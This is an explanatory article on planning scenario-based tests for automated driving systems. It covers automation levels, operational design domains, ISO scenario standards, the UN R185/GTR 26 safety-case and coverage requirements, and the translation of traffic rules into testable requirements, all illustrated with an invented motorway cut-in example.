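# Planning the testing of automated driving systems: requirements, scenarios, coverage and pass/fail criteria

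## What is being tested, and the words used for it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, on a sustained basis, without a person supervising. Robotaxis use such systems, as would a private car that allowed its owner to read a book while it drove on the motorway. Someone has to check whether the system drives safely enough before it goes on sale, and again whenever its software changes.

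### Who drives, and where

The usual scale for driving automation comes from J3016, a document published by the engineers' association SAE International (2021). It sorts features into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to what the human and the system each do. J3016 uses the term "dynamic driving task" for steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and responding to events. The term excludes choosing the destination and the route.

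At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road and step in when needed. If a Level 1 cruise control fails to detect a car cutting in, the driver is supposed to brake. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment.

Systems at Level 3 and above perform the whole driving task while they are on, and only these systems are ADSs. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was built for. A Level 3 system may alert the person in the driver's seat, keep driving for at least several seconds, and rely on that person to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop on its own, so the people inside are passengers and may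 sleep. Waymo's robotaxis are a familiar example (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*). A Level 5 system would do the same on any road, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a system's automation level based on its design intent, so nobody can work out the level by observing the vehicle. A Level 3 feature that can sometimes stop safely on the hard shoulder is still Level 3, because its user must be ready to take over when it can't. Tests can therefore show only whether a system fills the role its manufacturer gave it. From Level 3 up, that role includes noticing in time that the system is reaching its limits, a task that driver assistance leaves to the human.

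Those limits make up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the makers designed the system for: types of road, speeds, weather, light, traffic and the state of the lane markings. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, by day, at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions have to hold at once, but the boundary is not always sharp. In another SAE example, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines uses its map and the car ahead to get across a short faded stretch, then asks its user to take over when the lines disappear for longer. A higher level of automation does not necessarily mean a harder driving task. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, with no weather, cross traffic or strangers on the track.

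The worked example from here on is an invented Level 3 feature. It drives on motorways with separated carriageways and visible lane markings, at up to 130 km/h, and its user does not have to watch the road. The test covers an ordinary event in which a slower car in the next lane moves into the gap in front. All figures for this feature and this car are also invented.

### Broken parts and working parts that fall short

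Suppose the front radar loses power, the software keeps using outdated data about the road, and a second later the feature hits the car that cut in. A malfunction caused this crash. Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.

They might also find that nothing had broken. Every sensor and processor met its specification, but the software counted the other car as belonging to the next lane until its whole body had crossed the line, and by then there was too little room. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but whose design or sensing is inadequate. Because there is no broken part to repair, the engineers have to change the design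 or narrow the conditions in which the feature operates.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes both standards, calls the two kinds of safety "distinct, necessary, and complementary" in ISO 34502, a volume of its *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022). To find malfunctions, engineers mostly start from the system and ask what happens when each part fails. To find design shortfalls, they can also start from the traffic and ask which situations would trouble any vehicle with physical sensors and brakes. ISO 34502 takes the second approach. Its results carry over between systems that face the same traffic, which suits a regulator who cannot see inside the product, but the analysis does not cover weaknesses peculiar to one implementation, such as a learned classifier that misreads a certain kind of trailer. ISO leaves those to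 analysis of the system itself.

ISO 34502 also leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between system and user. Leaving out the interface is a large omission for a Level 3 feature, because the fallback depends on a person who may be reading when the alert sounds. Testing that handover requires other methods, with human subjects.

### Why distance is not enough

Makers of driver assistance systems have traditionally validated them by driving very long distances on test grounds and public roads. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged that this is not economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. Serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a fleet must drive an enormous distance before a crash-free record is good evidence of safety, and that record may no longer apply once the software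 changes. Most of the distance is also uneventful, and hours of steady lane-following provide little evidence of how a system handles another vehicle cutting in at short range. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, call this problem the "approval-trap" and add that established test methods assume a human driver who can step in when the technology fails. Road driving is still needed to find situations nobody had thought of, which chosen tests cannot do, and UN News (2026) lists real-world trials alongside simulation and track testing in its account of the new UN regulation on automated driving.

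### Scenario, test scenario, test case

The alternative is to deliberately test the system in the situations that matter. ISO 34505 (2025), the volume on test cases in ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, defines the basic terms. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, usually including the automated vehicle and its interactions with others while it drives. A test scenario is a scenario intended for testing and assessment.

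A test case contains more than a test scenario. It has a particular objective and specifies the inputs, the steps, the platform (a simulator, a test track, a public road) and the expected results, which serve as the pass/fail criteria. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses a shorter definition from an early edition of the SOTIF standard, in which a test case is a scenario with pass/fail criteria added. ISO also allows a test scenario to include the criteria, in which case the two terms can mean the same thing. The longer definition is more useful for planning because the same scenario can be used for several objectives and on several platforms.

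### One situation in three forms

The amount of detail a scenario needs depends on the phase of development. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, went through the development process in ISO 26262 and found that the needs of different phases conflict. Experts discussing hazards need plain language. Engineers writing technical requirements need physical quantities with ranges, because "keep a safe distance" has to become a number of metres. Testers need exactly one value for each quantity so that the run can be repeated. The three engineers therefore proposed a separate format for each group, in a German paper in 2017 and its English version in 2018.

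A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary. A *logical* scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each parameter a range. A *concrete* scenario has one value from each range. In the paper's example, a car follows a truck along the right-hand lane of a motorway, in a curve. In the logical scenario, "curve" becomes a range of radii, "lane" becomes a range of widths, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is farther along the lane than the car. Engineers may also specify how often each value occurs in real traffic, or how two parameters depend on each other, as lane width does on curve radius.

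In functional form, the cut-in reads: *the feature is driving in the left lane of a straight two-lane motorway, in daylight on a dry road, and a slower car in the right lane pulls out in front of it.* The other two forms, with invented numbers, look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 60 to 130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Closing speed (own speed minus the other car's) | 0 to 60 km/h | 30 km/h |
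| Gap, bumper to bumper, when the other car first touches the lane marking | 5 to 80 m | 25 m |
| Lateral speed of the other car | 0.5 to 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The logical scenario also needs a condition on which values can be combined. An own speed of 60 km/h and a closing speed of 60 km/h are each within range, but together they would mean that the other car is changing lanes while stationary. Requiring the other car to travel at 40 km/h or more removes such combinations.

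The concrete case is fairly mild. A closing speed of 30 km/h is 8.3 m/s, so the 25 m gap closes in three seconds if neither car brakes. The same logical scenario also contains a cut-in at 10 m with a closing speed of 60 km/h. That gap closes in 0.6 seconds, and matching the other car's speed before contact would take a deceleration of about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The limit of what braking can prevent lies somewhere between these two cases. A pass in the mild case is therefore almost no evidence about the rest of the range, and a crash in the extreme case may not be evidence against the feature.

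Steps of 10 km/h for both speeds, 5 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for lateral speed already give 2,944 permitted combinations, even with the weather, light and type of vehicle held fixed. With finer steps the number grows without limit. The probability that real traffic produces exactly 120 km/h, 30 km/h, 25 m and 1.0 m/s is zero, as it is for any single point on a continuous scale. ISO notes this in its definition of exposure, the measure of how often a scenario occurs. Frequency is therefore meaningful only for a set of concrete scenarios, such as all cut-ins with a gap under 20 m.

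Even a concrete scenario does not fix what the automated vehicle does, so whether the cut-in ends in a smooth adjustment or a collision depends on the system under test. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of concrete motorway scenarios from recorded traffic, therefore describes the outcome as hypothetical. The four numbers also do not fix the other car's exact path, so two laboratories could run "the same" cut-in with different steering curves. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. When a supplier reports a count of concrete scenarios, it is worth asking which kind it means.

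The three levels are still in use. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* mentions a car manufacturer that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system. ISO now uses the same names, with an "abstract" level added between functional and logical.

To turn the concrete cut-in into a test case, a tester adds an objective (show that the feature avoids a car pulling out at moderate closing speed), a platform (perhaps simulation first), the steps that bring both cars to their starting positions, and the expected result. If the expected result is only "no collision", a feature could pass by braking so hard that a car behind would be unable to stop in time.

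A test programme develops from such cases in a fixed order. It starts with a requirement, a statement of what the feature must do about cars that cut in, precise enough that a test can show the feature violating it. Testers then take scenarios from specifications or recorded traffic. Coverage measures how much of the scenarios' parameter ranges the tests have exercised, and selection decides which of the thousands of combinations to run. Each run needs a verdict and an environment in which that verdict can be trusted, whether simulator, track or road. The plan sets out who runs which tests and in what order, how much testing is enough before release, and which tests to repeat when the software changes.

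## What regulators and standards ask of a test programme

The company behind the motorway feature must satisfy the law in each market before selling it there, and that law determines who examines the evidence and what kind of evidence counts. Until 2026 the United Nations had a regulation for only one narrow type of ADS, automated lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted general regulations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework meant for anything from motorway driving to complex city streets.

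### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum adopted the rules in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical requirements are nearly the same, but they belong to different treaties and have different legal effects.

R185 falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval. An authority in one country examines a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval, so much depends on the first authority. The forum's meeting reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), record that Switzerland's delegate asked whether a paragraph on the competence of authorities also applied to countries that merely receive an approval. The British delegate answered that it applied only to the country granting it.

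GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no authority approves them before sale. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each party should begin bringing all or part of a global regulation into national law once the forum has voted for it. A party that finds it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. GTR 26 therefore binds no manufacturer until a government has acted on it. The reviewer of the evidence may also differ between regulations. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews it under R185 and a designated assessor under GTR 26.

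R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft regulation on 30 July 2026, and the treaty gives them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by 30 January 2027, R185 will be adopted and enter into force that day. At the time of the vote, UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A country that objects is not bound, and a country that agrees may still give notice that it will not apply R185 when it enters into force. R185 will therefore very probably apply in most, but perhaps not all, of the countries where a company planning tests in December 2026 wants to sell.

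### What R185 requires of the tests

Under both versions the manufacturer must produce a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft. The rules also require an audited safety management system (the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks), tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after sale. The standard for the driving itself is a competent and careful human driver. The forum's working party on automated vehicles has drafted guidance on interpreting the rules. A July 2026 proposal for that guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the human-driver standard.

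The test results are therefore evidence for an argument that the company writes itself, though several paragraphs of R185 limit its freedom in doing so. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so its quotations are more useful than its commentary.

The company must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, and show that the method covers "nominal, critical, and failure situations". It must draw on recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. Nominal situations are normal driving, critical ones require prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and in failure situations a fault compromises the system's ability to drive. A cut-in can be any of the three. If the slower car pulls out 70 m ahead at almost the same speed, the situation is nominal. The concrete cut-in at 25 m, which leaves three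 seconds to respond, is critical. If the front radar loses power while the other car is crossing the lane marking, it is a failure situation. A list of cut-ins that all assume working sensors would not cover failure situations.

Paragraph 7.3.2.14 requires the company to explain how it chose scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including scenarios in which the system must begin its fallback, and which techniques it used to explore the parameter space. For the motorway feature, the company would have to test, for example, a car cutting in just as the lane lines disappear and the feature has begun asking its user to take over. It would also have to explain why it ran some of the 2,944 combinations in the invented grid and skipped others.

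Paragraph 7.3.2.16, which creates the most work for planners, requires the safety case to include verification and validation plans that set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The passages that Foretellix quotes prescribe neither a metric nor a number, so the company must choose both and defend them. Suppose it divides each cut-in parameter into bands and aims for at least one run in every permitted combination of bands. An assessor could legitimately object that one run per combination is too few where the gap is short, or that the grid ignores rain. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has proposed guidance on judging coverage by several measures together, since none is sufficient alone.

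Assessors look at the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests, so one can fill a gap in another. For example, a test track may be unable to stage a cut-in at 10 m with a closing speed of 60 km/h without endangering a driver. Simulation can cover that case if the company can show that its simulator is credible there. The evidence also has to include conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD. An annex allows coverage to be measured on the system's behaviour as well as on the scenarios it is given. This matters because diverse scenarios may exercise only one response, for example if the feature brakes in all 500 varied cut-ins and never has to decide whether to change lanes.

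Under R185, road testing is one of three sources of evidence, and assessors must judge all the evidence for "coverage, consistency, and relevance". A large distance driven without a plan would do badly on coverage, but a fleet's recordings of thousands of real cut-ins would be relevant. Foretellix concludes that distance driven is not evidence under R185, but none of the passages it quotes supports so strong a claim.

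### Tests by the authority itself

Approval also involves confirmatory testing, in which the assessor chooses tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Paragraph 8.3.3.1 of R185 governs these tests, and the Commission proposed an explanation of it in April 2026. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor chooses scenarios based on the feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may consult the system description, the safety concept and the claims made, and may test inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. The tests can be virtual if they stay within what the simulation tools can credibly do.

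Three days before that, SAE International had proposed wording for a different situation, in which the assessor notices a gap in the manufacturer's evidence. Under the proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the assessor could name the missing situations, ask for further test evidence under agreed protocols, and decide whether the scenarios already tested needed variations. Without such a power, the manufacturer would largely choose what is assessed as well as supply the evidence. The assessor would still have to notice the gap, and someone who reads a safety case full of cut-ins by cars may not think to ask about a motorcycle.

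Confirmatory tests are useful mainly for checking whether the manufacturer's evidence can be trusted, because an authority will run far fewer tests than the manufacturer does. A few dozen cut-in tests could show that the simulated car brakes better than the real one, which would cast doubt on every simulated result in the file. But if the car passed them all, that would be little evidence of how it handles the thousands of combinations nobody drove.

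### The European Union's scenario list

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs approval of the ADS of fully automated vehicles, is more specific. It also requires a safety management system and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, but it adds parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios, which both manufacturers and authorities must use. Two companies with similar vehicles therefore face some of the same situations. The regulation does not cover the motorway feature because the feature's user has to take over on request.

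Even with a list of scenarios, the company still has to search for others. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, wrote guidance on the regulation with one appendix on generating and covering scenarios and another on safety targets. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, then added a volume on type-approval tests and the ODD.

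In March 2026 the European Union amended its rules for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a car park with nobody driving. Manufacturers could previously obtain approval only for small series. Regulation 2026/481 lifts that limit for valet parking, on the reasoning that the technology is ready for large-scale production and that UN rules on steering and braking now accommodate such vehicles. It also adds performance requirements and safety validation "through selected scenarios". The recitals justify the special treatment on the grounds that valet parking is confined to parking areas and very low speeds. These conditions suit a fixed list of scenarios, because stopping distances are short and relatively few things can happen between the entrance ramp and the bay. An equally convincing list for a motorway at 130 km/h would be much harder to write.

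### China and the United States

China has already turned the global text into binding law, with additions. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, new types of vehicle must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028. China's delegate told the forum's working party in January that the national rules would start from the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. The industry ministry confirmed this in June in Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), and said it would also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse. The motorway feature would have to meet these rules to be sold in China, even if a European authority had accepted its safety case.

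The United States helped write GTR 26 but has not made it binding. When NHTSA invited comments on the draft in January 2026, it asked about technical merit, effects on innovation and conflicts with existing federal safety standards. In July it opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, on verification and validation, and on the behaviours a system should master. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. NHTSA is also seeking to extend its crash-reporting requirement for these systems by three years, in streamlined form. Federal regulators get most of their evidence from these crash reports, after deployment. An American manufacturer can therefore start selling without showing a federal official its test plan, although individual states set their own conditions for operating on their roads.

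### A process from ISO

R185 requires a manufacturer to have a documented method for its scenarios but lets it choose the method. The ISO series on test scenarios offers one. The standards are voluntary, and following them does not guarantee approval, but they give the company and the assessor a shared procedure to discuss. ISO 34505, the 2025 volume on test cases, describes four stages: evaluating scenarios, generating test cases from them, executing the tests and evaluating the results.

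Evaluation comes first because there are always more scenarios than the budget can cover. It can consider exposure, meaning how often a scenario occurs, and criticality, meaning how close the scenario comes to a collision and how severe that collision would be. A cut-in at 80 m by a car travelling at the same speed happens all the time and endangers nobody. An extreme cut-in at 10 m is presumably rare, and braking can't prevent the collision. The motorway team would learn more from cut-ins between these extremes, where a good system avoids a collision and a mediocre one doesn't.

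The team then turns the chosen scenarios into test cases, often several from one scenario. The concrete cut-in at 25 m might become a simulated case on avoiding the collision, another on how hard the feature may brake with a car close behind, and a track case in which an engineer cuts power to the radar. The team has to write down the expected result for each case before the run. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the car did.

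During each test, the team has to record what happened as well as what the test case prescribed. A simulator can repeat 25 m exactly, but on a track the driver of the other car may start moving across at 27 m, and that two-metre difference changes the time available by about a quarter of a second.

After a run, the team first checks whether it matched the planned test. If it did, they compare the behaviour with the expected result. They still have to interpret any failure, because the fault may lie in the feature, in the simulator's tyre model or in an expected result that no car could achieve. The team may also return to the first stage because of the outcome. For example, if the feature only just stops in time at 25 m, the scenarios at 20 m and at higher closing speeds are worth re-examining.

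Other volumes in the series supply what this process depends on. ISO 34503 gives a structured way to describe an ODD, so that "motorways in moderate rain" becomes a set of attributes that tests can refer to. ISO 34504 covers sorting scenarios into categories, which helps a team check whether its 400 cut-ins are all versions of the same thing. ISO 34502, the volume on risks that start from the traffic, sets out the overall safety evaluation during development. BSI's *Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives its scope as limited-access highways, and excludes comfort and traffic flow. The motorway feature fits within that scope, but a company building a robotaxi for city streets would have to extend the framework itself.

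### Fixed tests or a safety case

Regulators traditionally prescribe a test and a limit for a car part, such as a maximum stopping distance from a set speed. The UN rules on ADS contain far fewer such tests and limits. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

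One reason not to prescribe specific tests is the variety of vehicles. R185 covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to heavy lorries, and the forum's mandate for the next phase of drafting requires rules to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A prescribed cut-in test at 120 km/h would be useful for the motorway feature but meaningless for a shuttle that never exceeds 30 km/h. The AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing, supported the draft GTR because it relies more on performance requirements than on prescriptive ones.

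A second reason is that a company given a list of scenarios can prepare for just those. It might tune the feature to handle a cut-in at exactly 25 m and never discover that it misjudges cars at 18 m. The French transport directorate, DGITM (2025), has concentrated since 2022 on methods for generating scenarios, because systems have to cope with everything reasonably foreseeable. It found that recommending a finite list could contradict that aim, but it did not reject lists altogether and went on to weigh their opportunities and risks.

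The strongest argument for fixed tests is consistency. Two laboratories that run the same prescribed cut-in should reach the same verdict, but two authorities may judge the same safety case differently. Under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient authority's approval would also be valid in the stricter one's country, so manufacturers would have a reason to apply to the most lenient authority.

The present wording gives some grounds for this worry. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that compares the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of R185 with the assessment provisions in section 8. Some requirements have no matching assessment, and the reverse is also true. The United Kingdom asked whether section 8 should be aligned, simplified or removed. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group pointed to another gap,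 which affects the motorway feature. They argued that the text does not clearly define when the handover from system to driver begins, and they want a rule that an advance notice to the user does not count as the start. Until governments settle this, testers checking whether the user had enough time will not know when to start timing.

The guidance document should narrow the differences between authorities. The drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes to it at a meeting in July, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists simulation credibility and confirmatory testing among its subjects. The forum is scheduled to adopt it in March 2027, some weeks after R185 is due to enter into force, so the first applicants may have to apply without the final version.

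Car makers have mostly welcomed the approach. Their international association, OICA, praised the rules for bridging the two treaties and their different certification systems. Its complaints have been about administration. In September, it and two other trade associations objected to a proposal on who may certify management systems, because the change would lead to the same system being approved two or three times. A safety case gives manufacturers more freedom than a prescribed test would, so their approval is weak evidence that the approach is strict enough.

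Learned systems make the choice harder. In October 2026 Japan raised the case of end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. It is hard to tell why such systems act as they do, and their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce. A safety case would have little evidence to explain how the system reasons about a car cutting in, so testing would matter more. But individual tests are also weaker evidence when behaviour is hard to reproduce, so the company would need to repeat the same scenario many times and make a statistical claim about the results. In the same month the Netherlands proposed moving further towards management audits, with an AI management system. Regulators would then not have to write product-specific test procedures for AI or approve updated models afresh.

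Monitoring in service is supposed to catch what the tests and the argument missed. This is sensible because no company will foresee every situation, but it means that part of the learning takes place on public roads, among drivers who never agreed to take part. How much of it should happen there depends on how thorough the testing was before release, and R185 leaves that to the company's coverage target and the assessor's opinion of it. The group revising the rules meets for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Any manufacturer seeking approval sooner will have to agree with its own authority on what counts as reasonable coverage, preferably before it runs the tests.

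## Turning rules, hazards and operating conditions into testable requirements

Before a company can agree with an authority on how much testing is enough, it needs test requirements that describe what the tests should show. Engineers have to write these themselves because laws and regulations rarely contain sentences precise enough to test.

### Where requirements come from

Traffic law applies to the motorway feature as it does to any driver. In Germany, section 4(1) of the road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. Vehicle regulations add duties for the manufacturer. Annex II of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has usable wording, although the regulation does not bind a Level 3 feature. Point 1.1.3 requires anticipatory behaviour towards vehicles that cut in, point 2.1.1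 requires emergency braking or steering to avoid foreseeable collisions, and point 3.1 requires the system to recognise the limits of its ODD.

The 2024 volume of the official guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues gives no interpretation of the first six points of Annex II, which contain most of the requirements on driving itself.

The remaining requirements come from the company's own work. Hazard analysis identifies dangers that no law mentions, such as spray that hides a lane marking. The operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions in which each requirement has to hold, and its boundary creates further requirements. At Level 3, the company also has to specify how the feature asks the user to take over and what it does until the user responds.

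### From a legal sentence to a requirement

Point 1.1.3 shows why engineers start by splitting rules into separate requirements. It requires anticipation, smooth speed control and low risk around pedestrians, cyclists, crossing vehicles and vehicles that cut in. A car might slow down smoothly for a vehicle that cuts in but still end up two metres behind it. If the whole point were a single requirement, a tester could not say whether that run passed.

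Each part then needs conditions, a measurable response and a threshold. The conditions include speeds, gap, weather and whether all sensors are working. An observer outside the car can measure whether it "starts to slow before the other car is fully in the lane", but not whether it "anticipates".

The next step is to check whether the draft requirement is testable. If the feature only "shall be able to brake for vehicles cutting in", braking once satisfies the requirement, whatever the feature does afterwards. Timing the response from "when the feature detects the car" requires access to the software's internal signals, and late detection does not count against the feature. Starting the clock when the other car touches the lane marking avoids both problems. A requirement may also be impossible to meet, such as "no collision" when a car pulls out 10 m ahead at a closing speed of 60 km/h. Finally,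 two testers with the same recording should reach the same verdict.

### Conditions that defeat working sensors

Some conditions that belong in a requirement are hard to think of. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses the term *triggering condition* for a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a system with no broken parts. Examples can include low sun shining into the camera, spray from a lorry's wheels, or a trailer whose shape was missing from the software's training data.

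Analysts look for triggering conditions by following information through the system. They ask what degrades each sensor, which objects the software might misclassify, and what the planner assumes about other drivers. They also go through the ODD one attribute at a time and read crash reports for anything they missed. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022) suggests systematically combining road layouts, manoeuvres, traffic hazards, poor visibility and malfunctions to reduce the risk of omitting a rare but severe case. For example, a system may handle a cut-in or low sun alone but fail when a car pulls out from directly under the sun.

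The standard sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Low sun hides a car that is cutting in | No example is possible; road driving and random variation search for these |
| **Not hazardous** | An ordinary cut-in on a dry road, which the feature handles | Harmless situations that nobody has listed |

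Developers can write requirements only for scenarios they know about. They find new scenarios through analysis and exploration, then either redesign the system to make the known hazards harmless or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the feature doesn't encounter them.

A triggering condition usually changes the conditions of a requirement, not the required response. For example, the feature must still keep its distance when the sun is low ahead. If the design cannot do this, the team can exclude low sun from the ODD, but must then add a requirement that the feature recognise low sun and ask its user to take over in time. Annex II lists light intensity among the conditions that a system must recognise, along with rain, snow, fog, time of day, lane markings and type of road.

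### One brake command, four ways to go wrong

Glare and spray come from outside. Other hazards arise inside the system, when every component does what its specification says but the combination is dangerous. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding them. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, here a collision, and draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They then take each command and ask when it would be dangerous. For the brake command during a cut-in, the answers might be:

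| Brake command | Danger |
|---|---|
| Missing | The feature runs into the car that cut in |
| Given when it should not be | The feature brakes for a car that is staying in its own lane, and the car behind hits it |
| Too early or too late | Braking starts when too little room is left |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The feature releases the brakes while still closing in, or slows to a crawl on a motorway |

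The analysts then look for causes. A late command could come from a slow sensor, or from software that is slow to recognise the other car's lane change. A search for component failures would miss the software's delay. The analysts also restate each dangerous entry as a draft requirement. For the late command, the requirement is that the feature must begin braking within a stated time of the other car touching the lane marking.

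STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show which of these dangers matters most. Its results also depend on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the user, who may press the accelerator during the cut-in, they will miss the hazards that involve her.

### How much distance is safe

The StVO rule has no number in it. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked one out from the physics of braking. The safe distance is the feature's own braking distance, plus the distance it covers before it reacts, minus the braking distance of the car ahead:

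d = v² / 2a − w² / 2b + v · t

Here v is the feature's speed, w is the other car's speed, a and b are their respective maximum braking decelerations, and t is the reaction time. The engineers at the Technical University of Munich assumed a = 10 m/s², b = 10.5 m/s² and t = 0.3 s.

Other readings of the rule give very different distances. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a two-second gap and a German rule of thumb, which sets the distance in metres at half the speed in km/h. It describes the Munich paper as using the rule of thumb, but that paper uses the braking formula. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a three-second gap from American practice and found that human drivers fell short of it by about 10% on average.

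| Reading of "safe distance" | Gap at 120 km/h behind a car at the same speed |
|---|---|
| Braking formula | 13 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 60 m |
| Two seconds | 67 m |
| Three seconds | 100 m |

The braking formula gives such a short gap because it assumes a machine's reactions, a dry road and excellent brakes. With a reaction time of one second, it gives 36 m. Lawyers who defined the terms of the same rule for the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) could define them only partially, because stopping distance depends on road surface, tyres and weather. The rule also contains the word "generally", which allows exceptions. They therefore wrote two versions, one that detects definite compliance and one that detects definite violation. A test team could do the same and have a person review any run that fits neither version.

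Rules against hindering others are even vaguer. Maierhofer and colleagues count a car as impeding traffic if it drives at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the permitted speed with no slow vehicle ahead. Of the recorded drivers, 99.79% complied, so the threshold catches only extreme cases. Manas and colleagues describe how researchers analysed hundreds of human lane changes to find how much sideways movement typically interferes with other traffic. The United Kingdom's April 2026 proposal for guidance on the draft UN regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives examples instead. It lists joining from a slip road and waiting to turn as normal interactions, which do not count as unreasonable disruption even though others have to adjust their speed.

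### The rule as a formula

A distance formula cannot express what happens over time, and a cut-in needs that. The feature may have kept a perfect distance until another driver took half of it away, and it needs time to get it back. Maierhofer and colleagues handle this with temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true when. They extracted the rules from statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, restated them in plain language that lawyers could check, defined the building blocks, and combined these into formulas. With shortened names, their safe-distance rule is:

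`G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ safe_distance )`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the recording |
| same_lane | The two cars share at least one lane |
| in_front | The other car's rear bumper is ahead of the feature's front bumper |
| ∧, ¬ | And, not |
| O[0, 3 s] | At some moment in the last three seconds |
| cut_in | The other car is across the marking and heading into the feature's lane |
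| P | At the previous moment |
| ⇒ | If everything to the left is true, what follows must be true |
| safe_distance | The gap is larger than the braking formula gives |

The part `cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)` is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. The full formula requires a safe gap whenever a car is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in within the last three seconds.

In the invented concrete cut-in, the feature is driving at 120 km/h when the other car enters the lane 25 m ahead at 90 km/h. The required gap under the braking formula is 36 m, so the actual gap is 11 m too short, and the feature has three seconds to correct the shortfall. It can do so by braking steadily at about 2.9 m/s², starting after 0.3 seconds.

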